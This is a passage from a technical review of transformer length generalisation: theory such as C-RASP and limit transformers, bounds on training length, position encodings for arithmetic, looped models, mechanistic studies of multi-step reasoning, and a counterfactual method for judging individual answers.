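| Parity | no | no better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |

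A procedure that copies strings without repeated tokens can fail on strings with them, although the two tasks look almost the same to a person. If no token repeats, the model can look up the last token it wrote in the prompt and write the token that follows it. If the prompt is "a a b a" and the model has just written "a", that token matches three positions in the prompt. The model then has to keep track of its position, and a rule for doing that may not carry over to longer strings.

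The condition about varied data explains how a model can use one procedure throughout its training range and still fail beyond it. When Zhou and colleagues trained counting models on sequences of a single length, the models did not generalise at all. If every training sequence has 20 numbers, for example, a model might learn to stop after 20 numbers, which is always correct during training.

Long carries cause a similar problem in addition. They are rare in random sums, so a program that uses only a few columns to the right fits most of the training data. Zhou and colleagues made addition easier by putting a letter before each digit to mark its place, as in "a4b7 + a3b8 = a8b5". With these letters, models could add longer random numbers. On sums with the longest possible carries, models that wrote the answer from right to left succeeded, but those that wrote it from left to right needed training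 data with an even mix of short and long carries.

Zhou and colleagues claim only that the existence of a short RASP-L program predicts success, not that the trained weights resemble that program. The evidence for the "no" rows is weaker than for the "yes" rows, since failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists.

### A guarantee for an idealised learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues proved part of the conjecture for an idealised learner, not for ordinary training. This learner is given the correct output for every input up to length *n*/2. From the transformers that can read *n* tokens, it picks one that fits all those outputs perfectly and is about as simple as possible. A transformer counts as simple if it has few layers and heads, small weights, low numerical precision and little attention between distant positions based on position alone. The learner repeats this for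 larger and larger *n*.

The theorem concerns an imaginary *limit transformer*, which can read inputs of any length. It can use position through *local* rules, which depend on the distance to a nearby token, such as the previous one, and *periodic* rules, which depend on a repeating pattern, such as odd and even positions. If a limit transformer can do the task, then for every *n* above some threshold, the learner will get all inputs up to length *n* right. The converse also holds, provided that the complexity of the transformers the learner picks stays bounded.

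The proof works because the limits on complexity leave only a finite number of algorithms. Suppose one of three candidates is correct, another first fails at length 12, and the third first fails at length 70. Once the training inputs include every string of up to 70 tokens, only the correct algorithm is left. The theorem guarantees that such a length exists but does not give its value.

Huang, Yang and colleagues used C-RASP to find out which tasks qualify. C-RASP is a language whose programs count the earlier tokens that meet a condition, add or subtract the counts, and compare them. A C-RASP program can decide whether a string has more *a*s than *b*s with two counts and a comparison. No C-RASP program can compute parity, even with local and periodic rules.

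Attention helps explain the difference because it takes averages. Changing one 0 to a 1 raises the share of 1s by 0.1 in a string of 10 tokens, but by only 0.001 in a string of 1,000. That change affects the answer to a majority task only when the counts of 0s and 1s are nearly equal, but it always changes the answer to a parity task.

Periodic positional encodings help a model decide whether a string of *a*s has an even length, because it only has to check whether the last position is odd or even. They don't help with parity, because the 1s can be anywhere in the string, so the model can't use a fixed pattern of positions to tell how many there are.

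For copying with repeats and for addition, the proof splits the input into two halves of length *N*. In a limit transformer with only local and periodic rules, all the information from the first half that is used in processing the second fits into about *C* log *N* bits, where *C* is a constant. Doubling *N* from 1,000 to 2,000 raises log₂ *N* only from about 10 to 11, while an arbitrary string of 0s and 1s grows from 1,000 bits to 2,000. For long enough strings, *C* log *N* bits are too few to record the string that has to be copied.

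This implies that no single limit transformer of this kind can add numbers of every length, so the learner would have to choose increasingly complex transformers as the numbers grew. A real transformer might still generalise from eight-digit to sixteen-digit sums.

The theory also predicted the results of ordinary training. Huang, Yang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. Among 17 simple pattern-recognition tasks, the models generalised on the 13 that have C-RASP programs and failed on the other four. One of those four tasks was to decide whether the last letter other than *e* is a *b*, which is easy for people. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time, do well on these tasks, so the difficulty seems to lie in how transformers process sequences.

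### How long the training inputs must be

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, estimated the training length that the theorem leaves open. They considered two limit transformers, one that does the task correctly and one produced by a learner, and asked up to what input length the two must agree to guarantee that they agree on all inputs.

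The proof replaces each long input with a short one on which both transformers behave almost as they do on the long one. For example, if their outputs depend only on the share of 1s, an input with 600,000 1s in a million tokens produces the same output as one with six 1s in ten tokens. A learned transformer that gives the correct output for the short input therefore also gives it for the long one.

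For one-layer transformers with limited precision, it is enough for the two to agree within ε on all inputs up to a length *N* of the order of

max(2^(*p*/γ), *L*²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε²)

Here *p* is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores. *L* measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of the position pattern, |Σ| is the number of token types, and τ is how far back local rules reach. Halving the permitted error multiplies the second term by 4, and doubling the period multiplies it by 128. The first term can also be large, reaching 65,536 with 8 bits of precision and a gap of 0.5.

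These lengths are sufficient but may be far longer than necessary. In experiments by Izzo and colleagues, the error of one-layer models levelled off as test inputs grew longer. Consistent with the bound, this final error was lower when the training inputs were longer and higher when the task had a longer period. Izzo and colleagues also proved a bound for a class of two-layer transformers, and this bound grows exponentially with the size of some of the weights.

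Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, found bounds on the training length sufficient for generalisation to longer inputs, for one-layer C-RASP programs and some with two layers. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, then proved that no method can compute a sufficient length for all two-layer programs. They showed how to write a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if its letter counts solve a given equation in whole numbers. Anyone who could compute how long a string must be to distinguish this program from one that accepts nothing could test every string up to that length to learn whether the equation has a solution. It has been proved that no algorithm can determine this for all such equations.

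The result concerns the worst case and depends on how precisely the transformer can compute inside its attention heads. Yang and colleagues proved that a computable length exists for transformers with fixed precision throughout, which are closer to how real ones run. This length grows exponentially with program size, and in the worst case no shorter length is enough.

Both results assume that the learner sees every string up to the required length. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, allow for a random sample of *N* strings of up to *K* tokens, and find that longer strings can be worth far more than additional ones. With high probability, the error rate on strings of any greater length is at most

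*B* / (*N* × *a*(*K*))

where *B* depends mainly on the sizes of the two transformers. If there are two token types, *a*(*K*) is the chance of getting at least *C* heads in *K* coin tosses, where *C* is a length that depends on the transformers. Suppose *C* is 15. With strings of 15 tokens, *a*(*K*) is the chance of 15 heads in a row, or 1 in 32,768. With strings of 30 tokens, it is about 57%. Doubling the length of the strings therefore reduces the number needed for the same guarantee by a factor of nearly 19,000. Below 15 tokens there is no guarantee at all.

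This theorem covers transformers without position encodings, so it doesn't directly apply to addition. But Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment with a similar pattern, in which models of 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers could generalise to 60 digits. More data made little difference beyond a certain point.

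### Matching digits by position

To use the same addition rule in every column, a model has to find the two digits that belong in each one. How easily it can find them depends on its *position encoding*, the way a transformer represents each token's position. A learned absolute encoding gives each position its own trained vector, while a relative encoding represents the distance between two tokens. The rotary encoding, common in open language models, represents this distance by rotating each token's vectors by an angle proportional to its position. When the model compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles matters.

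*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) compared relative and absolute position encodings on a simple task, copying the token a fixed number of places back. One-layer models were trained on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. When the target was the previous token, the model with a rotary (relative) encoding was still 83% accurate on sequences of 48 tokens. The accuracy of the model with a learned absolute encoding fell to about 7%, close to the 5% expected by chance.

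The absolute model fails on longer inputs because training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the trained range. Its attention tends to stay on a position inside that range. The rotary model still attends the right distance back, but its attention spreads over more tokens. On the curve Singh and colleagues fitted, the target gets about 94% of the attention at 12 tokens and 54% at 48. Accuracy can therefore fall with length even though the rule for choosing a token stays the same.

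Looking back a fixed distance is not enough for addition, because the distance between matching digits grows with the length of the numbers. With one token per digit, the units digits are three tokens apart in 47 + 38 and nine tokens apart in a sum of two eight-digit numbers. Han, Chai and Wang (2026) prove in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* that a single attention head that uses only relative position cannot extend a rule to longer inputs if the required distance keeps growing. They exclude addition from the theorem because it also depends on what the digits are. A model with several layers could also find the right digits in other ways. Still, the growing distance helps explain why lining up columns is hard.

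Two methods from 2024 removed this difficulty by giving digits in the same column the same position. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, call theirs *Abacus embeddings*. They also write each number with its units digit first, so that carries move in the direction of writing. For 47 + 38 = 85, the positions are:

| Token | 7 | 4 | + | 8 | 3 | = | 5 | 8 |
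|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Abacus position | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The model still needs trained vectors for digit positions beyond the length of its training numbers. McLeish and colleagues therefore started counting positions at a random number from 1 to 100 during training. A 20-digit number counted from 81 trains the vectors for positions 81 to 100, although the model never sees a 100-digit number during training. Their best models trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and reached 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums.

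In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) used a similar method to train one-layer models on numbers of up to 10, 20 or 30 digits. Median accuracy stayed above 95% up to 70, 135 and 200 digits respectively, and 200 was the longest they tested. They also proved that a one-layer transformer with shared positions can add numbers up to a finite length that grows exponentially with the size of its vectors.

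Adding layers did not help on long sums, and six-layer models did slightly worse than models with one to five layers. Cho and colleagues suspect that the extra capacity let the six-layer models learn shortcuts. A larger model has more capacity to learn a correct procedure, but also to learn procedures that work only at the training lengths.

These results are compatible with the theorem about addition, which covers ordinary absolute positions. Once the designer has lined up the columns, the model only has to learn what to do in each one. A general-purpose language model isn't given this alignment, so it must also learn which digits belong together.

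### Bracketed expressions of any depth

*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) builds still more of the procedure into the network. A universal transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, so it can take more steps on harder problems. The paper's model evaluates expressions in which brackets mark every operation. On each pass, it counts brackets to find the most deeply nested parts and replaces them with their values. It stops when no brackets remain.

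For example, one of their tasks is arithmetic in which only the last digit of the answer counts. Given ((2 + 3) × 4), the first pass replaces (2 + 3) with 5, and the second replaces (5 × 4) with 0, the last digit of 20. The network needs only a small table of single operations, which it can reuse at any depth of nesting.

Ito and colleagues proved that a network with hand-set weights correctly evaluates logical expressions of any depth. They then trained the same design from random weights, using only expressions with one or two levels of brackets. All ten training runs succeeded for arithmetic, as did nine of ten for logic and nine of ten for ListOps, a task with operations such as finding the largest number in a list. The trained models solved every test problem at depths from 3 to 30. The longest problem had more than 41,000 tokens.

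The brackets alone don't explain this. Ito and colleagues gave the same training to standard looped transformers, which also reuse their layers. With learned positional encodings, a looped model solved 100% of arithmetic problems at depth 2 but only 10%, the chance rate, at depth 3.

Ito and colleagues' own design largely restricts the model to the intended procedure. The model can combine tokens only within the same innermost brackets, and it converts its results back into exact tokens after each pass, so small errors don't build up. It also ignores the order of tokens within a bracket, so as described it could not tell 5 − 3 from 3 − 5. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that it needs complete brackets and doesn't directly support long addition with carries.

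### Shortcuts for step-by-step tasks

Some procedures treat every input alike but work only on a limited range of inputs. A *finite automaton* is a machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. To compute parity, which is whether a string has an even or odd number of 1s, it needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and switches between them at each 1. Following this procedure one step at a time works for a string of any length.

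A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't take a separate step for every symbol in a long string. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can simulate an automaton using far fewer layers than the automaton takes steps. One way is to combine neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes three rounds for eight symbols. If each layer does one round, ten layers can handle 1,024 symbols. The model would use the same procedure on all strings up to that length and fail on longer ones.

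A still shorter way to compute parity is to count the 1s and then decide whether the total is even. A network that has only seen totals up to 40 could learn the answer for each of them without learning anything about 41. Liu and colleagues found that trained transformers do learn shortcuts, which can be accurate on the training distribution but unreliable outside it.

Two models can also learn different procedures for the same task and differ in how far they generalise. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. The models consistently learned one of two mechanisms:

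- Some combined the rearrangements in groups, much as in the pairing method.
- Others first worked out whether the result was an even or odd number of swaps away from the starting order, then used grouping to choose among the orders that remained. With five objects, this first step reduces 120 possible orders to 60.

Models that used grouping alone tended to generalise better. The even-or-odd step is itself a parity problem, which may be why it extends badly. Both mechanisms can give right answers throughout the training range, so even if a model uses one of them consistently, researchers still need to know which one.

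### The word-overlap rule

Inputs of ordinary length can also be unfamiliar. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected that models were relying on the rule that the second sentence follows if all its words appear in the first. This rule gives the right answer for "The judge and the baker sang" and "The baker sang", but the wrong one for "The judge thanked the baker" and "The baker thanked the judge".

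The models did very badly on test sentences written so that the rule gives the wrong answer. They had learned from a standard collection of sentence pairs in which the rule rarely fails, so training rarely penalised them for following it.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT on the same sentence pairs, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. On pairs where the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

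## Reusing a procedure beyond the training range, and where it breaks down

Researchers have traced some of the internal procedures that networks use on inputs training never covered. Most of this work uses small models trained on artificial tasks, where researchers control every training example and so know exactly which inputs are new.

### Joining variable assignment and addition

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on prompts such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?". The model has to find the value of b and then add 17 and 19, which gives 36. Addition wraps around at 59, so 40 + 30 is 11. Each item in the sum can be a number or one of 12 variables.

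The training data left out two kinds of input. About 30% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers never appeared in any form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, "c = 1, c + 3" was missing too. Some variables never appeared first in a sum, and others never appeared second. The model correctly answered 99.4% of sums with unseen pairs and 99.6% of sums with variables in unseen positions.

The model does this with two modules. The variable-assignment module uses one attention head in each layer:

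1. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it. The 17 then carries a label for b. The equals sign attends to the two items in the sum, so it also picks up a label for b.
2. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the number whose label matches its own, which is 17. If an item in the sum is already a number, the equals sign attends to it directly.

The addition module is the rest of the second layer. The attention head converts the two numbers into vectors and adds the vectors, and the MLP block turns the result into an answer. The activity of the MLP's neurons rises and falls in regular waves as the numbers increase, as in the small networks that place numbers around circles. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar circuit in an image generator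 that adds pairs of numbers it did not see in training.

Exoo and colleagues tested the addition module alone by giving it the vectors for every pair of numbers, and it got all but two pairs right (99.94%). They also found that the vectors entering the MLP block are nearly identical whether the same sum is written with variables or with plain numbers. The model therefore uses one addition procedure for both input subtypes, and only the way it fetches the numbers differs.

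The model learned that procedure long before it could apply it to some inputs missing from the training data. It learned to add in about 5,000 steps, then suddenly learned to look up variables between steps 5,300 and 5,400. But for another 9,000 steps it failed completely on two-variable sums with b second, a position b never held in training. Attention from the equals sign to b was too weak to fetch b's value, so the addition module never received the right number. The problem disappeared between steps 14,500 and 16,000, although the training data still contained no such sums. In a second training run, the same delay affected a different variable.

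To add unseen pairs correctly, the model also needed to train on at least a quarter of all pairs, and on at least one sum with two variables for every five with none. The test inputs were new combinations of numbers and variables it had already seen, and solving them took no more steps than in training.

### Facts that training never combined

A model can also learn a general rule for combining facts and still be unable to apply it to some of them. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that require two facts. For example, to complete "Barack's wife was born in", a model has to recall that Barack's wife is Michelle and then that Michelle was born in 1964.

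Researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The training data contained every fact on its own, along with many questions that required combining two facts. But 5% of the facts never appeared in any of these questions.

The model became almost perfect on new combinations of the other 95%, though this took about 50 times as many training steps as fitting the training data. Such delayed generalisation is called *grokking*. Its accuracy on combinations of the reserved 5% was still zero after two million steps.

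The model's circuit explains the difference. The first five layers look up the first fact and find Michelle, and the remaining layers look up the second fact and find 1964. Each layer has its own weights, so a fact stored in the early layers is not available to the later ones. To answer these questions, the model needs a second copy in the later layers. Storing that copy lowers the training loss only if the fact sometimes comes second in a training question, and the reserved facts never did.

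The procedure was therefore the same for both groups of facts, and Wang and colleagues could read the linking entity, such as Michelle, halfway through the network in both. The second step failed because the fact was not stored in the layers where that step looks it up. Anyone comparing only the first half of the circuit would have predicted success.

The same design did not have this problem when it compared two entities, for example by age. It looked up both ages together in the early layers, so one copy of each age was enough. It gave correct answers even for ages it had never compared in training.

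If the problem is that layers can't share facts, using the same weights in the early and late layers should help. Wang and colleagues tried this by making the last four layers identical to the first four. The model then learned to combine the reserved facts, but much more slowly than the others.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested the idea more fully with looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. With a single pass, their four-layer model is an ordinary transformer, and it never learned to combine the reserved facts. It learned to do so after about 7,000 rounds through the training data with two passes, and after about 2,000 with four. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computing as the two-pass model, failed however long they trained it. This suggests that sharing weights matters more here than having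 more layers.

Kohli and colleagues' activation patching results for the ordinary model differed slightly from those of the earlier study. For the reserved facts, they could read the linking entity only from about the seventh layer onward, which left few layers for a second lookup. On either account, the later layers could not complete that lookup. In the looped model, the second pass could use the same facts as the first.

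### Chains longer than those in training

Kohli and colleagues then tested how far a looped model can extend a chain of facts, starting with two-fact questions and adding longer ones whenever the model reached 95% accuracy. One model took more than 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of four facts, but only a few thousand more for each further fact, up to about 19. The model had probably found a rule it could reuse, since it would not be expected to speed up like this if it had to learn each length separately.

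The models could also handle longer chains of facts than they were trained on, but only if they ran for more passes than in training. After training on chains of up to 12 facts, a model trained with six passes could handle 14 facts, and one trained with eight passes could handle 19. Too many passes, however, made the model less confident in the right answer and could lead it to give a wrong one, which researchers call *overthinking*.

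Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined the internals of two such designs to find out what they reuse. In their main task, a prompt gives a starting entity and then a list of relations. An everyday equivalent is "Anna, mother, employer, city", which asks for the city of Anna's mother's employer. The training prompts had up to 12 tokens, one for the starting entity and up to 11 for relations. For each prompt, the training data gave only the final answer, not the intermediate entities.

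Both designs have three shared layers and no position encodings, but they differ in how they use them:

- The *matched* design (MR-Loop) makes one pass for each token in the prompt. It adds the original input back in before every pass and gives its answer at an end marker.
- The *decoupled* design (DR-Loop) makes between two and eight passes in training, chosen at random whatever the length of the prompt. It takes in the input only once and gives its answer at a blank position after the prompt.

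They differ in other details too, so the study can't tell us which difference causes them to behave differently.

### A running result at the end marker

The matched model stores the current entity at its end marker. On each pass, the marker attends to the next relation, and the model replaces the entity with the result. Liang and colleagues could read the correct entity from the marker after every pass, even in prompts of 15 tokens, which were longer than any in training.

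A test of whether the model uses this value put the marker's internal state from one prompt into another, which amounts to an interchange intervention. If the model works as described, it should then apply the second prompt's next relation to the first prompt's entity. It did so 95.2% of the time at the fourteenth relation, although it had seen at most 11 relations in training.

The model also has to track which relation comes next, which it does by changing the internal state of each relation token. A relation is *live* when it is ready for use and *consumed* once the model has used it. Liang and colleagues measured the average difference between the two states, the live signal, for relations 5 to 11, all within the training range. They then tested this signal on the fourteenth relation in 20-token prompts.

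| Internal state of the fourteenth relation | Accuracy on that step |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93.8% |
| Replaced with its later, consumed state | 9.4% |
| Consumed state plus the live signal | 93.8% |
| Consumed state plus a random change of the same size | 9.4% |

With the consumed state in place, the model skipped the relation and went to the next one. Adding the live signal made it use the relation again. The signal also worked at the seventeenth relation, raising accuracy from 9.4% to 85.9%. A signal measured inside the training range can therefore control the same step well outside it. The researchers tested the signal on the same 64 chains they had measured it on, though at different positions.

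This signal appears to pass between neighbouring relation tokens. Blocking attention between neighbours beyond the eleventh relation reduced average accuracy on the later steps from 84.0% to 0.6%, but left accuracy on the earlier steps mostly intact.

### Values that are readable but not usable

The decoupled model writes each intermediate entity at the position of the relation that produced it, rather than keeping a single running total, and the computation moves along the prompt by one or two positions per pass. In 73.4% of chains with 14 relations, replacing the entity at the fifth relation with one from another prompt changed the final answer to the one that followed from the new entity.

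Liang and colleagues tested whether the model uses the same rule at every step by copying the second entity in a chain to a later position and checking whether the model applied the relation that came next at that position. They scored each test by the highest average probability the model gave to the resulting entity on any later pass.

The score was 0.650 when the researchers copied the entity's internal state soon after the model had computed it, but only 0.038 when they copied the state from five passes later. The later state still contained the entity, since the researchers could read it correctly from that state 96.9% of the time.

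They call the first state *fresh* and the second *aged*. Adding the average difference between fresh and aged states to an aged state raised the score to 0.698, and subtracting it from a fresh state lowered the score to 0.031. The score also depends on the state of the position that receives the entity. Resetting that position to its state before the first pass lowered the score from 0.650 to 0.057, even though the earlier state still contained the right relation.

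Liang and colleagues use *computational status* for the distinction between holding a value and holding it in a form that the next step can use. The distinction also applies to the matched model, where a consumed relation stays the same but the model no longer selects it.

Researchers might be able to read the correct carry from the model's activations in both short and long sums, even if the model uses it only in the short ones.

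The correction for aged states also worked outside the training range, but less well later in the chain. The same corrected entity scored 0.555 when placed at position 12, 0.217 at position 14 and 0.115 at position 16.

Two other decoupled models, trained on different sets of relations, showed the same effect. In one of them, ageing lowered the score from 0.612 to 0.050, and the correction raised it to 0.935. In two other tasks, the live signal also controlled which input the matched design selected. But each model needed its own correction or signal, and the researchers examined only one trained model for each set-up.

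### Why long chains fail

Both designs eventually fail as inputs get longer. The matched model got every 12-token prompt right, but only 70.3% of those with 20 tokens and 1.6% of those with 30. The decoupled model got 96.9% right with 11 relations, 40.6% with 19 and 3.1% with 29, even when Liang and colleagues used the best-performing number of passes for each length.

A longer prompt makes the matched model worse at the earlier steps too, not just the later ones. The researchers compared 20-token prompts with 30-token prompts whose first 19 steps were identical. On steps 12 to 19, the model found the right entity 84.0% of the time in the shorter prompts and 5.5% of the time in the longer ones.

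In this model, a token can attend only to tokens before it, so the ten extra relations can't affect the first 19, whose internal states were the same in both prompts. Only the end marker comes after the extra relations, so the problem had to be there. When the researchers replaced the marker's state just before a given step with the one from the shorter run, accuracy on that step rose from 5.5% to 83.6%, and the marker's attention to the correct relation rose from 0.06 to 0.43.

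Each replacement was made in a separate run, and only the next step was scored. The result therefore shows where the fault is, but not whether one replacement would be enough to correct the final answer.

The live signal also weakens, from about 28 at the eleventh relation to 16 at the twenty-first and 9 at the twenty-third. In the decoupled model, the intermediate entities become less distinct, and the highest probability for the right entity falls from an average of 0.98 at the fifth step to 0.71 at the sixteenth.

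Once the matched model makes a mistake, it hardly ever recovers. In a separate set of 64 prompts with 20 tokens, 21 had an intermediate error with at least one intermediate step still to go. The model found a correct entity again in two of these, but did not stay correct in either. With 30 tokens, the model made an error in all 64 chains. It was briefly correct again in 22 but recovered in none.

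How each design stores its results may explain this. The matched model overwrites the previous entity on every pass, so it has no earlier result to return to. The decoupled model keeps its earlier results but can no longer build on them as they get older. More passes give neither model an obvious way to redo a step.

If a model can't recover from mistakes, it has to get every step right. Liang and colleagues write the chance of this as

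*S* = (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*_K)

Here *K* is the number of steps, and *h*ₖ is the chance of a mistake at step *k* if all the earlier steps were right. Unlike the formula for independent carry errors, this one allows the risk to vary from step to step and doesn't require the mistakes to be independent.

Suppose the risk of an error at each step is 2% for the first ten steps, 5% for the next ten and 20% for the ten after that. The model then completes 82% of chains with 10 steps, 49% with 20 and 5% with 30. If the risk had stayed at 2%, it would complete 55% of chains with 30 steps.

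Fading signals could make the risk rise in this way, even if the model follows the same procedure throughout. The risk at a given step can also depend on the length of the whole prompt, as the comparison between 20 and 30 tokens shows. Nobody has shown that large language models lose accuracy on long sums for the same reasons, and most of these models are not looped.

### Right answers without the expected steps

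Some looped models give correct answers on longer inputs although researchers can't find most of the intermediate steps. Liang and colleagues saw this in a task where the model starts with a number and repeatedly multiplies it by the next number in the prompt, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus *M*:

*s*ₖ = (*s*ₖ₋₁ × *x*ₖ + 1) mod *M*

The table shows which models could handle longer inputs than those in training.

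| Modulus | 11 | 19 | 25 | 29 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched design | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Decoupled design | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

Among the models with prime moduli (11, 19 and 29), only the matched model with modulus 11 succeeded. The researchers could read nearly all of its intermediate values. In the matched model with modulus 50, which also succeeded, they could read the intermediate values reliably only near the end.

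The reason may be that with a composite modulus, the model doesn't always need the earlier steps to get the right answer. Suppose the modulus is 50 and the next step multiplies the current value by 10 and adds 1. Current values of 3 and 8 both lead to 31, since 81 leaves a remainder of 31. All 50 possible values lead to 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41. If the following step multiplies by 5 and adds 1, all five of those lead to 6. The model can then be right without using anything that came before those two steps.

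With a prime modulus, this can happen only when a multiplier is 0. Any other multiplier maps different values to different results, so the model can't discard any differences between the values.

The answer tends to depend less on the early steps when the input is long. The starting value stops affecting the answer once the product of the later multipliers is divisible by 50. If the multipliers are drawn uniformly from 0 to 49, the last ten determine the answer about 68% of the time, and the last 20 about 94%. A model that used only the last 20 multipliers would therefore do very well on random inputs of any length.

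*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) first proposed this explanation for a different kind of model, which reasons in a series of internal vectors instead of in words. On two-step problems with modulus 50, Liang and Pan could read the intermediate value from those vectors, and patching showed that the model used it. With four or more steps, they could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate values. With prime moduli, accuracy fell and the intermediate values became hard to read or disappeared.

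Kohli and colleagues found the same problem with chains of facts. In an early version of their experiment, models trained on chains of up to 40 facts seemed to handle chains of 80. But when the researchers replaced the model's internal values one position at a time on a chain of 60, only the last few relations had much effect on the answer. In that data set, those last few relations were often enough to identify the final entity, wherever the chain had started.

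They rebuilt the data so that each relation always mapped different entities to different entities. A model then had to use the whole chain, and models that had appeared to succeed at 80 now succeeded only up to the much shorter length described above. Liang and colleagues built their chains the same way, so they are a better test of whether a model carries out every step.

A composite modulus makes shortcuts possible but doesn't guarantee success, since the decoupled model failed with modulus 50. The researchers' failure to read a step doesn't prove that the model skipped it. They looked for each value in the form the model uses for its final answers, and the model might hold earlier values in another form.

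A better test would use inputs on which the shortcut fails. With modulus 50, researchers could use only multipliers that share no factor with 50, such as 3, 7 and 9, because multiplying by them never maps two different values to the same result. For addition, they would need to include sums with long chains of carries.

### Learning length from a related task

A model trained on short inputs for one task can sometimes handle longer ones because it was also trained on a related task at that length. Cai, Lee and colleagues (*Extrapolation by Association*, 2025) trained six-layer transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the units digit first. Models trained only on addition failed on longer numbers.

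The researchers then trained models on addition together with two simpler tasks that used numbers of up to 32 digits. One task was to add each column and ignore the carries, and the other was to mark the columns that produce a carry. Some of these models could then add numbers much longer than 16 digits, often about as long as those they could handle in the simpler tasks.

Together, the two simpler tasks cover most of what addition requires. The model had practised finding the right digits and detecting carries at 32 digits, so it only had to combine these skills for the first time at that length. The model in *Assign and Add* joined its two modules in a similar way, though Cai and colleagues did not break addition down in the same detail.

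Training on longer inputs was not enough by itself. When the second task was to copy the first of two long numbers, addition did not improve beyond 16 digits. Subtraction with up to 32 digits did help. So did multiplication by 3 with written steps, in a version where the models were trained on addition up to 8 digits and multiplication up to 16. The researchers found similar effects in text and maze tasks. For example, training a model to find the shortest path through larger mazes helped it trace a full search through them, and vice versa.

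The transfer was strongest when the training lengths for the two tasks were within a factor of two of each other, so a model trained to add 16-digit numbers probably would not learn to add 256-digit numbers by practising carries at that length. The transfer was also unreliable, as models that differed only in their random starting weights got quite different results, and accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits rose and fell sharply during training.

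General training on text can also help. Cai and colleagues took copies of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, from different points in its original training and taught each one to add. Before this, the model could hardly do the task, but copies from later in its original training learned to handle longer sums than earlier copies did. Something the model had learned from text and code apparently helped with addition.

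Transfer between tasks was greater when the model used the same attention heads for both. We would expect this if the heads learn to find the right digits in long numbers during one task and then do the same in the other. But the evidence, which Cai and colleagues describe as initial, is a correlation. Models that learn both tasks well might be more likely to share heads.

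## Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs from internal mechanisms

Circuit stability can at best predict a model's accuracy on a whole type of input, but people who use a model usually want to know whether a particular answer is right. If researchers know how the model gets right answers on familiar inputs, they can check whether it processes a new input the same way, and distrust the answer if it doesn't.

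Huang and colleagues turned this idea into a method in 2025 and tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In their price-range task, the model answers prompts such as "Does the following item cost between $5 and $9? Item: $7."

In their study, "out-of-distribution" inputs are those that differ from the prompts they used to find the mechanism. This definition doesn't depend on the model's pretraining data, which researchers often can't inspect, so a price in lira counts as out-of-distribution even if the model read millions of lira prices during training. They chose prompt changes that lowered the model's accuracy.

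### Moving a new prompt's values into familiar prompts

The correct algorithm for the price task checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. Huang and colleagues took this algorithm from earlier research and used distributed alignment search to find where Llama stores the result of each check. They started with a *verified set* of ordinary dollar prompts for which they knew whether the model's answers were right, and searched using only the prompts it had answered correctly.

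To judge an answer to a new prompt, they use *counterfactual simulation*. Suppose the limits are ₤5 and ₤9, and the price is ₤7:

1. Run the model on the new prompt. If it answers yes and is using the algorithm, both checks must have come out true.
2. Choose a verified prompt with a different result, such as limits of $3 and $8 and a price of $12. This price passes the lower check but fails the upper one, so the answer is no.
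3. Copy the new prompt's upper check into the run on the verified prompt. Both checks are now true, so the answer should change to yes.
4. Repeat this with many verified prompts, and test the lower check in the same way.

With *k* swaps, the score is the share that give the expected answer:

score = (1/*k*) Σ 1[answer after swap *i* = expected answer *i*]

If 19 of 20 swaps work, the score is 0.95 and the model's answer to the lira prompt is probably right, whereas a score of 0.55 would make the answer suspect. Unlike interchange intervention accuracy, this score applies to a single prompt, because every swap takes its value from that prompt.

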